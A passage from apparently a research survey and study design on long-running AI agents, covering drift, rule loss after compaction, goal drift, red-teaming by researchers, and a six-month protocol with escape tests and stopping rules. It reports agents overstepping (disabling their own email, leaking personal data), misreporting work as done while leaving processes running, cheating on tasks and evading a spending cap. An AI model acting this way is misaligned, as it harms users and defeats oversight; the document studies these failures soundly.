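Repetition is the finding with the broadest support, because it occurred in all three projects and with models from several companies. GPT-4.1 got stuck in loops in the Village, and a year later GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's history instead of working. Grok's station fell into loops, and Gemini's kept repeating its catchphrase. Masumori and colleagues report that conversations between their agents could turn into self-reinforcing loops. The MIT team saw something similar in agents left alone for a few hours in one session. These cases may have different causes, since an agent that copies its own scripts has a different problem from two agents that keep answering each other.

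False beliefs that persist in memory are well documented, but the evidence comes from fewer sources. The two clearest cases are Gemini 2.5 Pro's beliefs about broken software and Gemini 3.1's about forbidden threads, both involving Google models in the Village. Neither case shows how common the problem is. In the MIT experiment, which used another company's model, deleting one false note improved an agent's towers. This makes it more credible that such notes affect behaviour.

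Beliefs spread between agents in the two projects where agents could talk to each other. In the Village, the contact list spread, as did doubts about computers that were in fact working, and the agents lost days of work by accepting each other's claims. In OpenLife, one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs, and the others benefited from accepting its warning because they didn't have to discover the fraud themselves. The radio stations provide no evidence on this, because each had only one agent.

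Agents also trusted strangers too easily, a problem that would not show up in a study of isolated agents. One example is the dollar that bought 131 mentions. In another, an OpenLife agent called liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who the sender was. No serious harm followed, and the OpenLife agents then began to keep a trust rating for each contact.

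Other findings each rest on a single case. One radio agent became an activist after one story, one Village agent published a plea for help, and one group of six agents grew apart. Masumori and colleagues also report that they have so far seen no harmful escalation, seizing of resources or attempts to escape containment, although they had removed the rule against self-preservation. But the six agents were in constant contact, so they count as one case, which is very weak evidence that these behaviours would not occur in other runs.

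## Shorter tests that stand in for months

Researchers who can't wait six months can speed up the simulated clock, so an agent completes a business year in hours. They can also create one suspected cause of slow change directly, for instance by giving an agent a summary that lacks a rule. Or they can ask people to try to break the agents, which fits many difficult encounters into a couple of weeks. Each substitute reproduces only part of a long run.

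### A business year in one run

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks for suppliers with a search engine, orders stock by email, and tells an assistant program to fill the machine and set prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies and estimates, once for each product, how well the product sells and how strongly buyers react to its price. A formula turns these estimates into daily sales, with adjustments for season, weekday and weather.

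A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time, and o3-mini got as far as simulated day 222. Each model had five runs, and one person played once for comparison.

| | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
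| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | Never, in 67 days |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Runs of the same model differed greatly. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked daily sales and noticed that weekends were busier. In its shortest run, it tried to fill the machine before its order had arrived, decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the daily fee continued, it reported the $2 charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Yet no Sonnet run ended below $476, so the agent that gave up lost at most $24. Final net worth is therefore a poor measure of how badly an agent broke down. Sonnet made money in three of its five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of between 15% and 95%.

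Most of the failures began when an agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed the goods were there that morning, although they could arrive later in the day. A person would have waited, but the agents tried to solve a problem that didn't exist, and few recovered. Like the backup agent's rule, this was a small early mistake that outlasted its cause. Simulated time is good at producing such mistakes, and this one took only hours to appear.

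Andon Labs has since built a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run covers a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The headline score averages five runs per model, so good results in four runs can mask a collapse in the other.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported the newest results in August. Three models ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The balances aren't comparable with the 2025 balances because this contest lasted longer and had competitors.

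A simulated year also contains much less activity than a real one. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a second-hand summary of Andon's description, puts a run at 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or 8 to 16 per simulated day. The two Claude agents in the mixed town of *Emergence World* took about 270 actions each per day. At that pace, the whole business year would amount to only 11 to 22 days of history for the agent.

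*AutoVend* (2026) lists similar simulations of supermarkets and online shops, most of which score an agent mainly by its accumulated profit. It adds that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### Is a full working text to blame?

The agents in the original *Vending-Bench* saw only their latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), though they could also keep notes of any length. Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents broke down because they reached this limit. Across nine models, they found a correlation of 0.167 between the average day on which agents reached the limit and the average day on which sales stopped. They concluded that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns.

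That correlation is weak support for the conclusion. With nine data points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. It also depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 but whose context window didn't fill until day 111. That model's average and worst results are identical, so its figures may come from a single run. Without it, the correlation would be 0.81. But even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove that a full context window causes breakdowns. A model that does little each day will reach both points later, because more simulated days pass per message.

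Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its working text had filled up. The text had stopped growing by then, so growing length can't be the direct cause. Forgetting still could be, because it begins only when the text is full and each new message pushes out an old one. In a separate comparison, agents on GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer working text than with a shorter one, so more room won't necessarily help.

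*CompAct-Bench* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of forgetting more clearly. It takes tasks that an agent had solved without compaction and has agents continue them from a summary. They solved 68.5% with the best summarising method and 56.7% on average across methods. Within each type of task, the length of the text before the summary had almost no relation to success (a correlation of at most 0.03 in either direction). Some of the loss may come from the choice of tasks, because an agent that solved a task once might fail at a second attempt even with the full text, but this less easily explains why length had so little relation to success.

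### Goal drift and inherited habits

An agent might also lose sight of its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with an agent that manages a simulated investment fund. Its instructions tell it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. News items and emails then press it towards the other goal, without ever instructing it to change. In the control runs there is no pressure. The drift score is

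GD = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in the control run, and φ_e is the same share under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. If the difference is negative, the score is zero.

Arike and colleagues ran four models with 20 random variations each. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents assigned to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents assigned to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents that their assigned goal was their only goal nearly eliminated the drift. In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

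To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The distance from the original instructions stayed the same, but drift almost disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents copy their own past behaviour. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. The scoring is also a reason for caution, because an agent that copies gibberish can't trade at all, and the test counts that as complete drift even though the agent hasn't adopted another goal.

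A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under the same pressure in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Over 30 steps, with ten variations each, all the models showed zero or near-zero goal drift. When each model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and continued for ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

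The comparison is good because each model faced the same kind of pressure with and without the bad history. But all the takeovers started from a single GPT-4o mini run, so all ten variations continue the same history. The score also counts stocks that an agent inherited and hasn't sold. In a related test, models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, which is a much milder failure than buying more of the wrong ones. The effect was also weaker in a second setting, where agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over under pressure.

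Operators of long-running agents create the same situation whenever they replace the model but keep the agent's history, as Andon Labs did at its radio stations. The new model may then continue a habit it would never have formed on its own, and a short test with an empty history would not reveal this.

### Rules that a summary leaves out

The best-supported cause of change in these experiments is the loss of a rule during compaction. Three projects gave agents a rule, compacted the working text, and checked whether the agents still obeyed:

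- Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks, such as forwarding a contract when a company rule forbids emails to outsiders.
- *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared summaries that kept the limits on an agent's authority with summaries that omitted them.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent on gpt-oss-120b suggest emails to delete, with the instruction not to act until told to.

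| Experiment | Violations before compaction or with the full text | Violations after compaction | Violations when the rule was kept or put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| *The Missing Boundary* | 0% | 87%, with the rules left out | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues (inbox) | 0% | 30% | 13% |

The last column matters most because it shows whether the missing rule was responsible or compaction did harm in some other way. In the first two experiments, restoring the rule removed the whole effect. The 87% isn't a typical rate, because that comparison used four domains that had already produced many violations. Chen's texts were only a few thousand tokens long, and his summaries were deliberately short. When he allowed summaries of 300 words instead of 15, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

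In the inbox experiment, restating the rule prevented only about half of the violations. Compaction had sometimes changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so an agent could receive the rule together with a summary that contradicted it. The summary kept the rule in 25 of 100 sessions, and agents deleted emails in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. The sessions combine 20 random variations with five wordings of the message telling the agent to continue, so they may not be fully independent.

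Chen also ran the tasks without any rule, and the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time. An agent that loses a rule mostly does what it would have done without it. This explains why compaction raised violations of arbitrary company rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of common safety norms by only six. Even without a rule, models avoid deleting a live database, but they haven't learned from training that a particular company bans emails to outsiders.

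The increase in violations also depended on where the rule appeared. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many scaffolds keep outside the summary. They rose by 50 points when a user had given the rule in conversation, and by 45 when it came from a memory entry. Two long studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions because their researchers put the rules in different places.

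Agents do not necessarily get worse with every compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested newer models on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper. They set the scaffold to compact at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and ran each task twice per setting. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on reproducing research papers when compaction came early.

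One set of tasks asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files, but those files didn't contain the rules. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Scoring only the finished program would not have revealed this loss. The mix of models may explain part of the increase, because the GPT models compacted most often and also lost more rules than Claude.

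However, losing the rules didn't start the cheating. The agents that cheated began before the first compaction, when they could still see all three rules. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even have led agents to drop the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in its summary.

Even the longest of these runs had few compactions compared with a six-month study. If an agent's working text fills every three hours, it goes through 1,440 compactions in 180 days and reaches the thirtieth on day 4. These experiments don't show whether the losses level off after that, or whether an agent would by then have written its rules into a file.

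### False entries in memory

A working text lasts hours, while a note can last for the whole run. The MIT island experiment, in which researchers erased individual notes, is still the clearest evidence that a single note can change behaviour.

Two other experiments help to separate the harm that bad notes do directly from the harm that comes from agents adding to them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, the driving agent performed well with a fixed memory of correct examples but quickly got worse when that memory contained noise, even though the agent added nothing to it. The bad entries were therefore enough to do damage, but this result isn't evidence that errors multiply. Testing for that requires letting agents write new entries, as Wang and colleagues did in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They warn that deleting a faulty rule does not by itself remove later entries derived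 from it. A short test that plants one false note in a clean memory and then erases it would make the repair look easier than it would be after several months.

Together, these experiments give strong evidence that lost rules cause change and good evidence that false notes do, at least in an agent's performance on tasks. The evidence that agents imitate their own history is suggestive. There is little evidence that the length of a text does much harm by itself.

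Experiments that change one thing at a time don't test how causes combine, as they did in the case of the backup agent. These experiments can confirm each step of such a chain, but they can't show how often the whole chain occurs. That depends on how often each step happens without a researcher causing it, which the experiments deliberately leave out.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Researchers can let people look for weaknesses instead of choosing a cause in advance. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to work with six agents and encouraged them to break the agents in any way they could. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

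In the best-known case, the agent Ash offered milder solutions before disabling its own email program to protect a researcher's fictional password. Ash's owner had to reinstall the program by hand. An agent that weighed the consequences could have suggested changing the password.

In another case, an agent called Jarvis managed a mailbox that contained its fictional owner's social security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for the number directly. That refusal alone would have made the agent look safe, but it later passed on the whole email, with the number and everything else still in it.

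A third set of tests tried to draw agents into endless loops. In one, two agents replied to each other for about an hour before stopping on their own, and in that time they designed a way to coordinate their work without being asked. In another, an agent was asked to monitor a file. It started two background programs that would never end and reported that the job was done. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent correctly listed the problems this would cause, but left both programs running.

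Some attempts failed. The first attempt to start a loop lasted about three minutes before the agent saw that nothing was changing and stopped. The agents complied with most requests from strangers but refused to hand over their configuration files. Doug, one of the Claude agents, became suspicious of a request to arrange a meeting with its owner and declined, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. The project's timeline lists sixteen cases and labels the last four "defensive".

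Four out of sixteen isn't a success rate, because the cases were selected and nobody counted all the attempts. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, and not to estimate how often agents fail. The method is efficient for that purpose. If an ordinary office agent meets one manipulative stranger a month, twenty researchers who each try once produce as many of these meetings in two weeks as that agent would have in 20 months.

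The method is much less useful for finding out what agents do by themselves. Humans began most of the actions, and the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work alone. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. An instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took several days to get right, because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered. Two weeks of such work are weak evidence of how an agent's habits would develop over six months without anyone correcting it.

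### What only elapsed time supplies

Researchers can copy an old memory into a short test or write a false one, but a memory they write contains only the mistakes they have thought of. Agents also accumulate state that nobody planned, such as the background programs that Ash left running. Each program is harmless for a day, and in a one-day test they are all deleted when the test ends. After six months, a machine may hold hundreds of these leftovers, some of which depend on each other. Researchers can copy that state into a short test only after an agent has run long enough to produce it.

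A simulated calendar can include only the outside events that its designers put there, such as a late delivery. In the original *Vending-Bench*, customers never tire of a product because GPT-4o fixed their reaction to prices when the product was introduced. Real people can lose interest without a designer arranging it. In the AI Village, the people who gave money in 2025 had largely lost interest a year later.

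Agents and people also react to what agents did earlier. A simulation can produce some of these reactions, as the vending contest did when one model undercut the price it had proposed itself. But only the participants that the designers included can react. After Ash reset its email program, its owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent read this as a confession and put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. This happened about a week after the researcher had first asked Ash to keep a secret, and Shapira and colleagues heard about the list from acquaintances outside their lab.

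## Putting a six-month study together

A study that takes six months of real time is hard to repeat, so researchers have to settle most choices before day 1. Some steps in this protocol for the example study are established practice in agent experiments or older fields, while others are proposals that still need to be tried at this length.

### The phases

| Phase | When | What happens | Status |
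|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary test | Four weeks before day 1 | Copies of the agents try to escape, and staff practise shutting down a world | Established in security testing |
| Registration | The week before day 1 | Researchers publish a time-stamped plan | Established |
| Baseline | Days 1–30 | Researchers only watch, and set their alarm thresholds | Established in quality control |
| Undisturbed observation | Days 31–120 | Nobody changes anything except under written rules | Proposal |
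| Planned disturbances | Days 121–180 | Each world faces one staged event, in random order | Established in medicine, a proposal for agents |
| Probes | Day 1, then every 30 days | Copies of the agents do the same short tasks | Proposal |
| Restoration | Days 181–240 | Researchers rerun saved states to test explanations | Established in short experiments |

The boundary test comes first because a gap can harm outsiders, and because a leak between two of the four worlds can leave only three independent ones. A shutdown procedure that nobody has practised is also likely to be slow when it is needed.

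The baseline lasts 30 days because the alarm charts need a reliable average. If agents skip about four checks a day, 30 days of counts give an average accurate to within about 0.7 checks a day, compared with 1.5 for one week. A long baseline can hide early faults, though. The backup agent turned off its check on day 3, so unchecked backups would count as normal on the charts. Researchers can also compare later results with the probes from day 1, before the agent turned off the check.

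The undisturbed period comes before the staged events because agents record events in their notes, and researchers can't remove those records without tampering with the notes. The password expiry on day 90 falls within this period and is part of the set-up in all four worlds.

The staged event could be a forged email that asks one agent for access to everyone's files. Akkil and colleagues suggest studying whether the damage from such an attack spreads and how the group detects it and recovers, as well as whether the first agent resists. Researchers would count how many of the other nine agents act on the request within a week and measure how long one of them takes to warn the rest.

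If two worlds received the email and two didn't, the p-value could not fall below 0.33. A staggered design allows a lower p-value with the same four worlds. One world gets the email on each of days 121, 131, 141 and 151, in random order. There are 24 possible orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If each world changes just after its own email and not before, only the order actually used fits the data well, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or 0.04. The schedule still leaves a month after the last email to see whether the effect lasts in that world.

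On each of those days, the other three worlds should receive a harmless email of the same length, so that the arrival of an email alone can't explain the difference. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of long-running security agents, uses such placebo messages. It also stores the order of the runs before the experiment begins and hashes the wording of the messages, so nobody can alter either unnoticed after seeing early results.

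### Measuring agents without changing them

Suppose a monthly probe asks the backup agent to show that last night's copy is sound. The agent reads the log, finds that the check is off and turns it back on. The probe has prompted the agent to fix the fault it was meant to measure, and the agent will look careful in later probes. An agent may also note that somebody tests it every 30 days, and neighbouring agents may read the note.

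The researchers avoid this by probing copies of the agents. They use a checkpoint to start ten copies of each agent in a sealed duplicate of its environment, give each copy the same half-hour task, and then delete the copies. The original agents continue without seeing the probe.

The copies must not share any outside service with the original, because a copy that deletes a message from a real mailbox also deletes it for the agent in the study. They need recorded or imitation services instead. Even then, a copy may notice that neighbouring agents have stopped answering. Short tasks make this less likely, but they can't measure behaviour that takes days.

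On every probe date, new agents with the same instructions and empty notes should do the same tasks, to help detect changes in the underlying model. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) points out that companies update deployed models without notice, so a long study has to separate the agent's development from changes in the model. If the new agents on day 60 perform differently from those on day 30, by more than chance would explain, the agents' histories can't be the reason.

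### Freeze the model or follow its updates

All four worlds in the example study should keep the same model version for 180 days, because a new model makes it hard to tell whether a change in behaviour is drift, as happened with Andon Labs' radio stations. Companies that deploy agents do replace the models, so a study that follows updates is more realistic, and researchers should test updates on copies of the worlds.

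When a suitable new model appears, the researchers would restore the latest state of each world twice, then run one branch on the old model and the other on the new one for a week. That gives four matched pairs and takes 560 agent-days. With so few pairs, even a rise in skipped checks in all four worlds under the new model would be weak evidence, because chance alone would move all four pairs in the same direction one time in eight.

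Researchers should decide in advance which new model qualifies, because otherwise they could wait for one that gives the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering a rule and then using the first eligible model released afterwards. The rule names the model families, sets checkable conditions such as a maximum price, and specifies what rate of unusable answers would make researchers move to the next model. In the paper's tests on labelling tasks with known answers, a choice of prompt or settings that had produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next in about 73% of cases. Those tasks were much simpler than running an agent for months, so the 73% may not apply, but the rule is still a safeguard that is easy to adopt.

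*Gubernaut* (2026), which tests software that regulates agents' simulated emotions, sealed its earlier results with a time stamp before adding another model, so the new model could extend those results but not alter them. The example study should seal its main results in the same way before anyone analyses the update test.

Some studies have to change models partway through, for instance because the company will withdraw the old model in month four. These studies should keep one arm on a fixed model version for as long as possible, preferably with two worlds in that arm rather than one.

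### A job, repairs and lost agents

Giving each agent a standing job, such as backups or filing, that takes about a third of its day and leaves the rest unassigned is a reasonable compromise, since an agent without a task may do very little and one with a full workload has no time for anything else. The job also lets researchers calculate rates, such as the share of 180 scheduled backups that the agent checked. The prompt shouldn't describe the agent as curious or tell it to keep busy, because that would partly determine what it does.

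*Morpheus.AI* (2026), an experiment in which agents build computer models of living tissue, has a good rule for handling failures. The researchers reran a test from scratch if the infrastructure failed, for example because a sandbox broke before the agent started, but they counted it as a result if the agent ran out of time or produced an invalid file. Those runs lasted at most four hours each. A six-month study can't start over when its infrastructure fails on day 100, so its researchers would restore the last checkpoint and log the repair as an intervention.

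Some failures are hard to classify. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an agent that accidentally killed the program running its own loop. This looks like a crash from outside, but the agent caused it, so it should count as a result. Whoever classifies failures should see the technical log without knowing which world it came from. Otherwise staff may be quicker to rescue a world that is going well.

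Replacing agents that fail can hide most of a problem. In a hypothetical study, each agent starts skipping checks after 60 days, and staff notice 15 days later and restart it with empty notes. Over 180 days, this happens twice, so each agent skips checks on 30 days, or 17% of the time. Left alone, it would have skipped them on 120 days, or 67%. The restarts also defeat the purpose of a six-month run, because no agent ever has notes more than 75 days old.

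Removing failed agents without replacing them causes a different bias. Suppose 12 of the 40 agents have stopped by day 180, and seven of the other 28, or 25%, skip checks. If agents stopped for reasons related to their behavior, 25% is a poor estimate for the 12 that stopped. Researchers can still give a range for all 40, from 18% if none of the 12 would have skipped checks to 48% if all of them would have.

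Measured inequality can depend heavily on whether dead agents are counted. In *Emergence World*, Akkil and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient only for surviving agents. The coefficient is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one agent owns nearly everything. The mixed town, with three survivors, scored 0.59. If its seven dead agents were counted as owning nothing, the score would be 0.88.

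In the example study, the scaffold should automatically restart a stopped agent up to three times, with its notes and files intact. Ordinary server software does much the same for crashed programs, so these restarts count as part of the set-up rather than a rescue. If the agent stops a fourth time, it counts as lost and is not replaced. Researchers can use restored copies to test what a replacement would have done.

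### What to register before day 1

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment to test whether showing a model a number beforehand pulls its estimates towards that number. The versions differed in the model, the wording, the questions and the treatment of outliers. In some, the effect was stronger than it usually is in people, and in others it was absent or reversed. A researcher could have published any of these versions as a reasonable experiment.

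Researchers who use Vaccaro's template for registering agent experiments report exact model versions, complete prompts, rules for retries and exclusions, and what they tried in pilots. Some economists object that registration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap repetition lets researchers search for a result they like. A six-month run is expensive to repeat, but researchers could define a skipped check in a dozen ways and try all of them on its record in an afternoon.

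The registration for the example study would fix:

- three main outcomes: whether the share of required checks completed in a week falls below 90% in a world, how many agents act on the forged email, and how far the probe results of experienced and new agents have moved apart by day 180
- the unit of analysis, which is the world for all three
- the sampling plan, with the random agent-days that people will read, the judge model and its prompt, and the number of human labels per month
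- the rules for interventions, including who may make one and how the analysis will treat the days after it

Everything else the researchers find is exploratory, though in a study of unprompted behaviour that may include the most interesting results. Vaccaro advises reporting such findings as unplanned and testing them in a separate registered study. In the example study, the researchers can run a first test within weeks by restoring saved states, but it would show only whether the behaviour recurs from the same history.

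Plans sometimes have to change too. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), which examines how agents decide what to measure again, registered each later change, with its date, before collecting the data it applied to. It also withdrew a rule capping repeat orders before its main run, after agents in trial runs evaded the cap by ordering under new names, most of which were not viable. A six-month study should likewise try its rules on copies first, since an agent that knows about a daily spending limit, for example, might pass its work to a neighbour.

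### Example stopping rules

| Trigger | Immediate action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| An agent contacts or changes anything outside the approved list | The person on duty cuts the world's connection within 15 minutes, saves its state and pauses it | The world resumes when two people outside the team agree that the cause is gone. A second case in any world pauses all four. If an outsider loses money or data, the study ends |
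| A test or alarm finds a way out of a world, or from one world into another | Software pauses every world with the same configuration, even if no agent has used the gap | The worlds resume after a repair and a full boundary test. Worlds that exchanged messages count as one from the first message |
| An agent spends over $250 in a day, about five times the expected amount | Software pauses the agent until the next day | The third pause counts as a loss |
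| The study spends 80% of its model budget before day 144 | Software pauses all four worlds | The researchers end all four on the same earlier date or find more money |

The time limits and amounts are proposals, and the pilot should show whether staff can meet them. A pause is also an intervention, because agents that resume after a week find expired jobs and unanswered messages. A world that ends on day 100 still counts as a world observed for 100 days.

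None of these rules allows researchers to end a world because its behaviour has become interesting. If they stopped on the first day with more than eight skipped checks, for example, every record would end on an unusually bad day.

Researchers can legitimately drop part of a study that is producing few results if they register a rule for doing so first. The original plan for *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) included an agent from another company. In a pilot of 120 episodes, that agent never showed the failure being studied, so the researchers dropped it under their registered rule and reported the change. Dropping it halved the experiment and left open whether the result holds for other companies' models. Zero failures in 120 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.5%.

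### People who take part

Anyone who agrees to write to the agents should know that they are dealing with AI, what the researchers record, how long they keep it, and how to withdraw. The researchers have to obtain this consent themselves rather than leave it to the agents. Tekofsky reports that agents in the AI Village designed an experiment and recruited 39 people for it, and that staff stepped in to prevent the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

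An append-only log makes it hard to delete a participant's messages if they withdraw. One established solution is to encrypt each participant's messages with a separate key and destroy that key on withdrawal. The hash chain stays intact if it covers the encrypted text. But agents may have quoted the messages in their notes, and restoring a checkpoint can bring the messages back. Researchers should explain this in the consent form and search old checkpoints for the messages before running them again.

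In the example study, the agents should be able to write only to each other and to people who have agreed to hear from them, because strangers can't consent before an agent writes to them. Even thank-you emails from the AI Village struck some recipients as spam.

Some operators have also taken steps to care for their agents. AI Digest lets retired agents return with their memory intact, and Tekofsky describes the help given to Gemini 2.5 Pro after its plea as possibly the first mental health intervention for an AI. Researchers who adopt such measures should write down when they apply, because comforting or resting an agent changes its history.

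### What it would cost

The model fees follow from a short formula:

cost = agents × days × (input tokens per day × input price + output tokens per day × output price)

Carlini gives a measured token rate. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler in two weeks, using 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. That is about 8.93 million input and 0.625 million output tokens per agent per day. In November 2026, the list price of Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Pricing* was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. For the example study, this gives

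40 × 180 × (8.93 × $4 + 0.625 × $20) ≈ $347,000

or about $48 per agent-day. The full budget also has to cover copies, machines, storage and people.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 7,200 agent-days | $347,000 |
| Probes, update test and restored states | 1,000 agent-days | $48,000 |
| Machines | $0.08 per agent-hour | $16,000 |
| Judge model | Two million actions, with 2,000 tokens read and 50 written for each | $9,000 |
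| Human reading and labelling | 780 hours at $50 | $39,000 |
| Someone on call day and night | 4,320 hours at $15 | $65,000 |
| Storage | Three copies of 2.6 terabytes for a year, at $25 per terabyte per month | $2,000 |
| Total | | $526,000 |

The wages and the storage price are invented. The machine rate is what Anthropic charges for hosting an agent while it runs, and a secure private server may cost more. The price for the judge model includes a 50% discount for processing the record in batches, which isn't available for the agents because they need each answer before acting. The human hours cover two people labeling 5,744 actions at three minutes each, and someone spending an hour on each of about 206 randomly chosen agent-days.

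The token rate is the least certain figure. Carlini's actual bill was just under $20,000, or about $89 per agent-day, and at that rate the total would be about $863,000. Higher token prices at the time explain part of the difference, and charges for cached text may explain more. The MIT island experiments cost roughly $6 per agent-hour, and at that rate the main run alone would cost over $1 million. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, the total would fall to about $328,000.

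Caching can reduce the bill, because rereading cached text with Opus 5.5 costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $4. But the cheaper cache lasts only five minutes, and an agent that takes 270 actions a day acts about once every five minutes. The researchers would probably need the one-hour cache, which costs $8 per million tokens to write.

A two-day pilot with ten agents would cost about $1,000 at the list-price estimate and provide a measured token rate to replace the borrowed one. The rate may still rise during the six-month study, as the agents accumulate notes and read more of them before each action.

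## How far the findings carry over to real deployment

The example study would cost about half a million dollars and describe forty agents that all run the same version of one model and write only to each other and to people who have agreed to hear from them. A company planning to deploy similar agents wants to know how they will behave with customers, real accounts and perhaps a newer model. How useful the study is to the company depends on whether the company wants to know that a behaviour can occur, how often it occurs, what causes it, or that it will not occur.

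### Four claims and what each needs

| Claim about deployed agents | Evidence from the isolated study | What must also be true after release |
|---|---|---|
| They can start skipping backup checks | One well-documented case | The model and scaffold are the same, and a disk can still fill up |
| They skip 3% of checks | Rates from many separate worlds | Agents meet the same situations equally often and respond in the same way |
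| False notes cause the skipping | Restored copies with and without the note | Deployed agents read and follow their notes in the same way |
| They never delete each other's files | No deletions in any world | The study included every situation that could lead to a deletion, often enough to catch rare cases |

A rate depends on circumstances that differ from one office to the next. Let wₛ be the share of nights on which an agent is in situation s, and rₛ the share of those nights on which it skips the check. The overall rate is

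R = Σ wₛrₛ

Suppose the disk causes an error on 2% of nights in the study. Agents skip the check on 30% of those nights and on 0.1% of all others, for an overall rate of 0.7%. In a company whose older disks cause errors on 10% of nights, the same agents would skip 3.1% of checks, more than four times the study's rate. The company could calculate this from its own error logs and the study's separate rates for nights with and without errors, but not from the 0.7% alone. It couldn't calculate the rate for a situation that never arose in the study, such as an angry customer.

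Findings about what causes a behaviour often carry over to deployment better than findings about how often it occurs, because an experiment shows which part of the set-up matters. For example, suppose an agent skips a check because of a false note, and deleting the note makes isolated copies of the agent run the check again. Deleting it will probably also help a deployed agent that uses its notes in the same way. The size of the effect may differ, since a deployed agent also has colleagues who might notice the missing check.

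It is hardest to support the claim that a behaviour will not occur. A behaviour that appears in none of a study's four worlds could still appear in as many as half of all worlds, and that limit applies only to worlds like those in the study.

### Users, permissions and scale

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that ordinary use of agents was very different from six months of unattended work. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. Half of Claude Code's stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted at least about 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the customers' tool calls, and 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible.

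Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic calls its estimates of that involvement an upper bound. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security evaluations.

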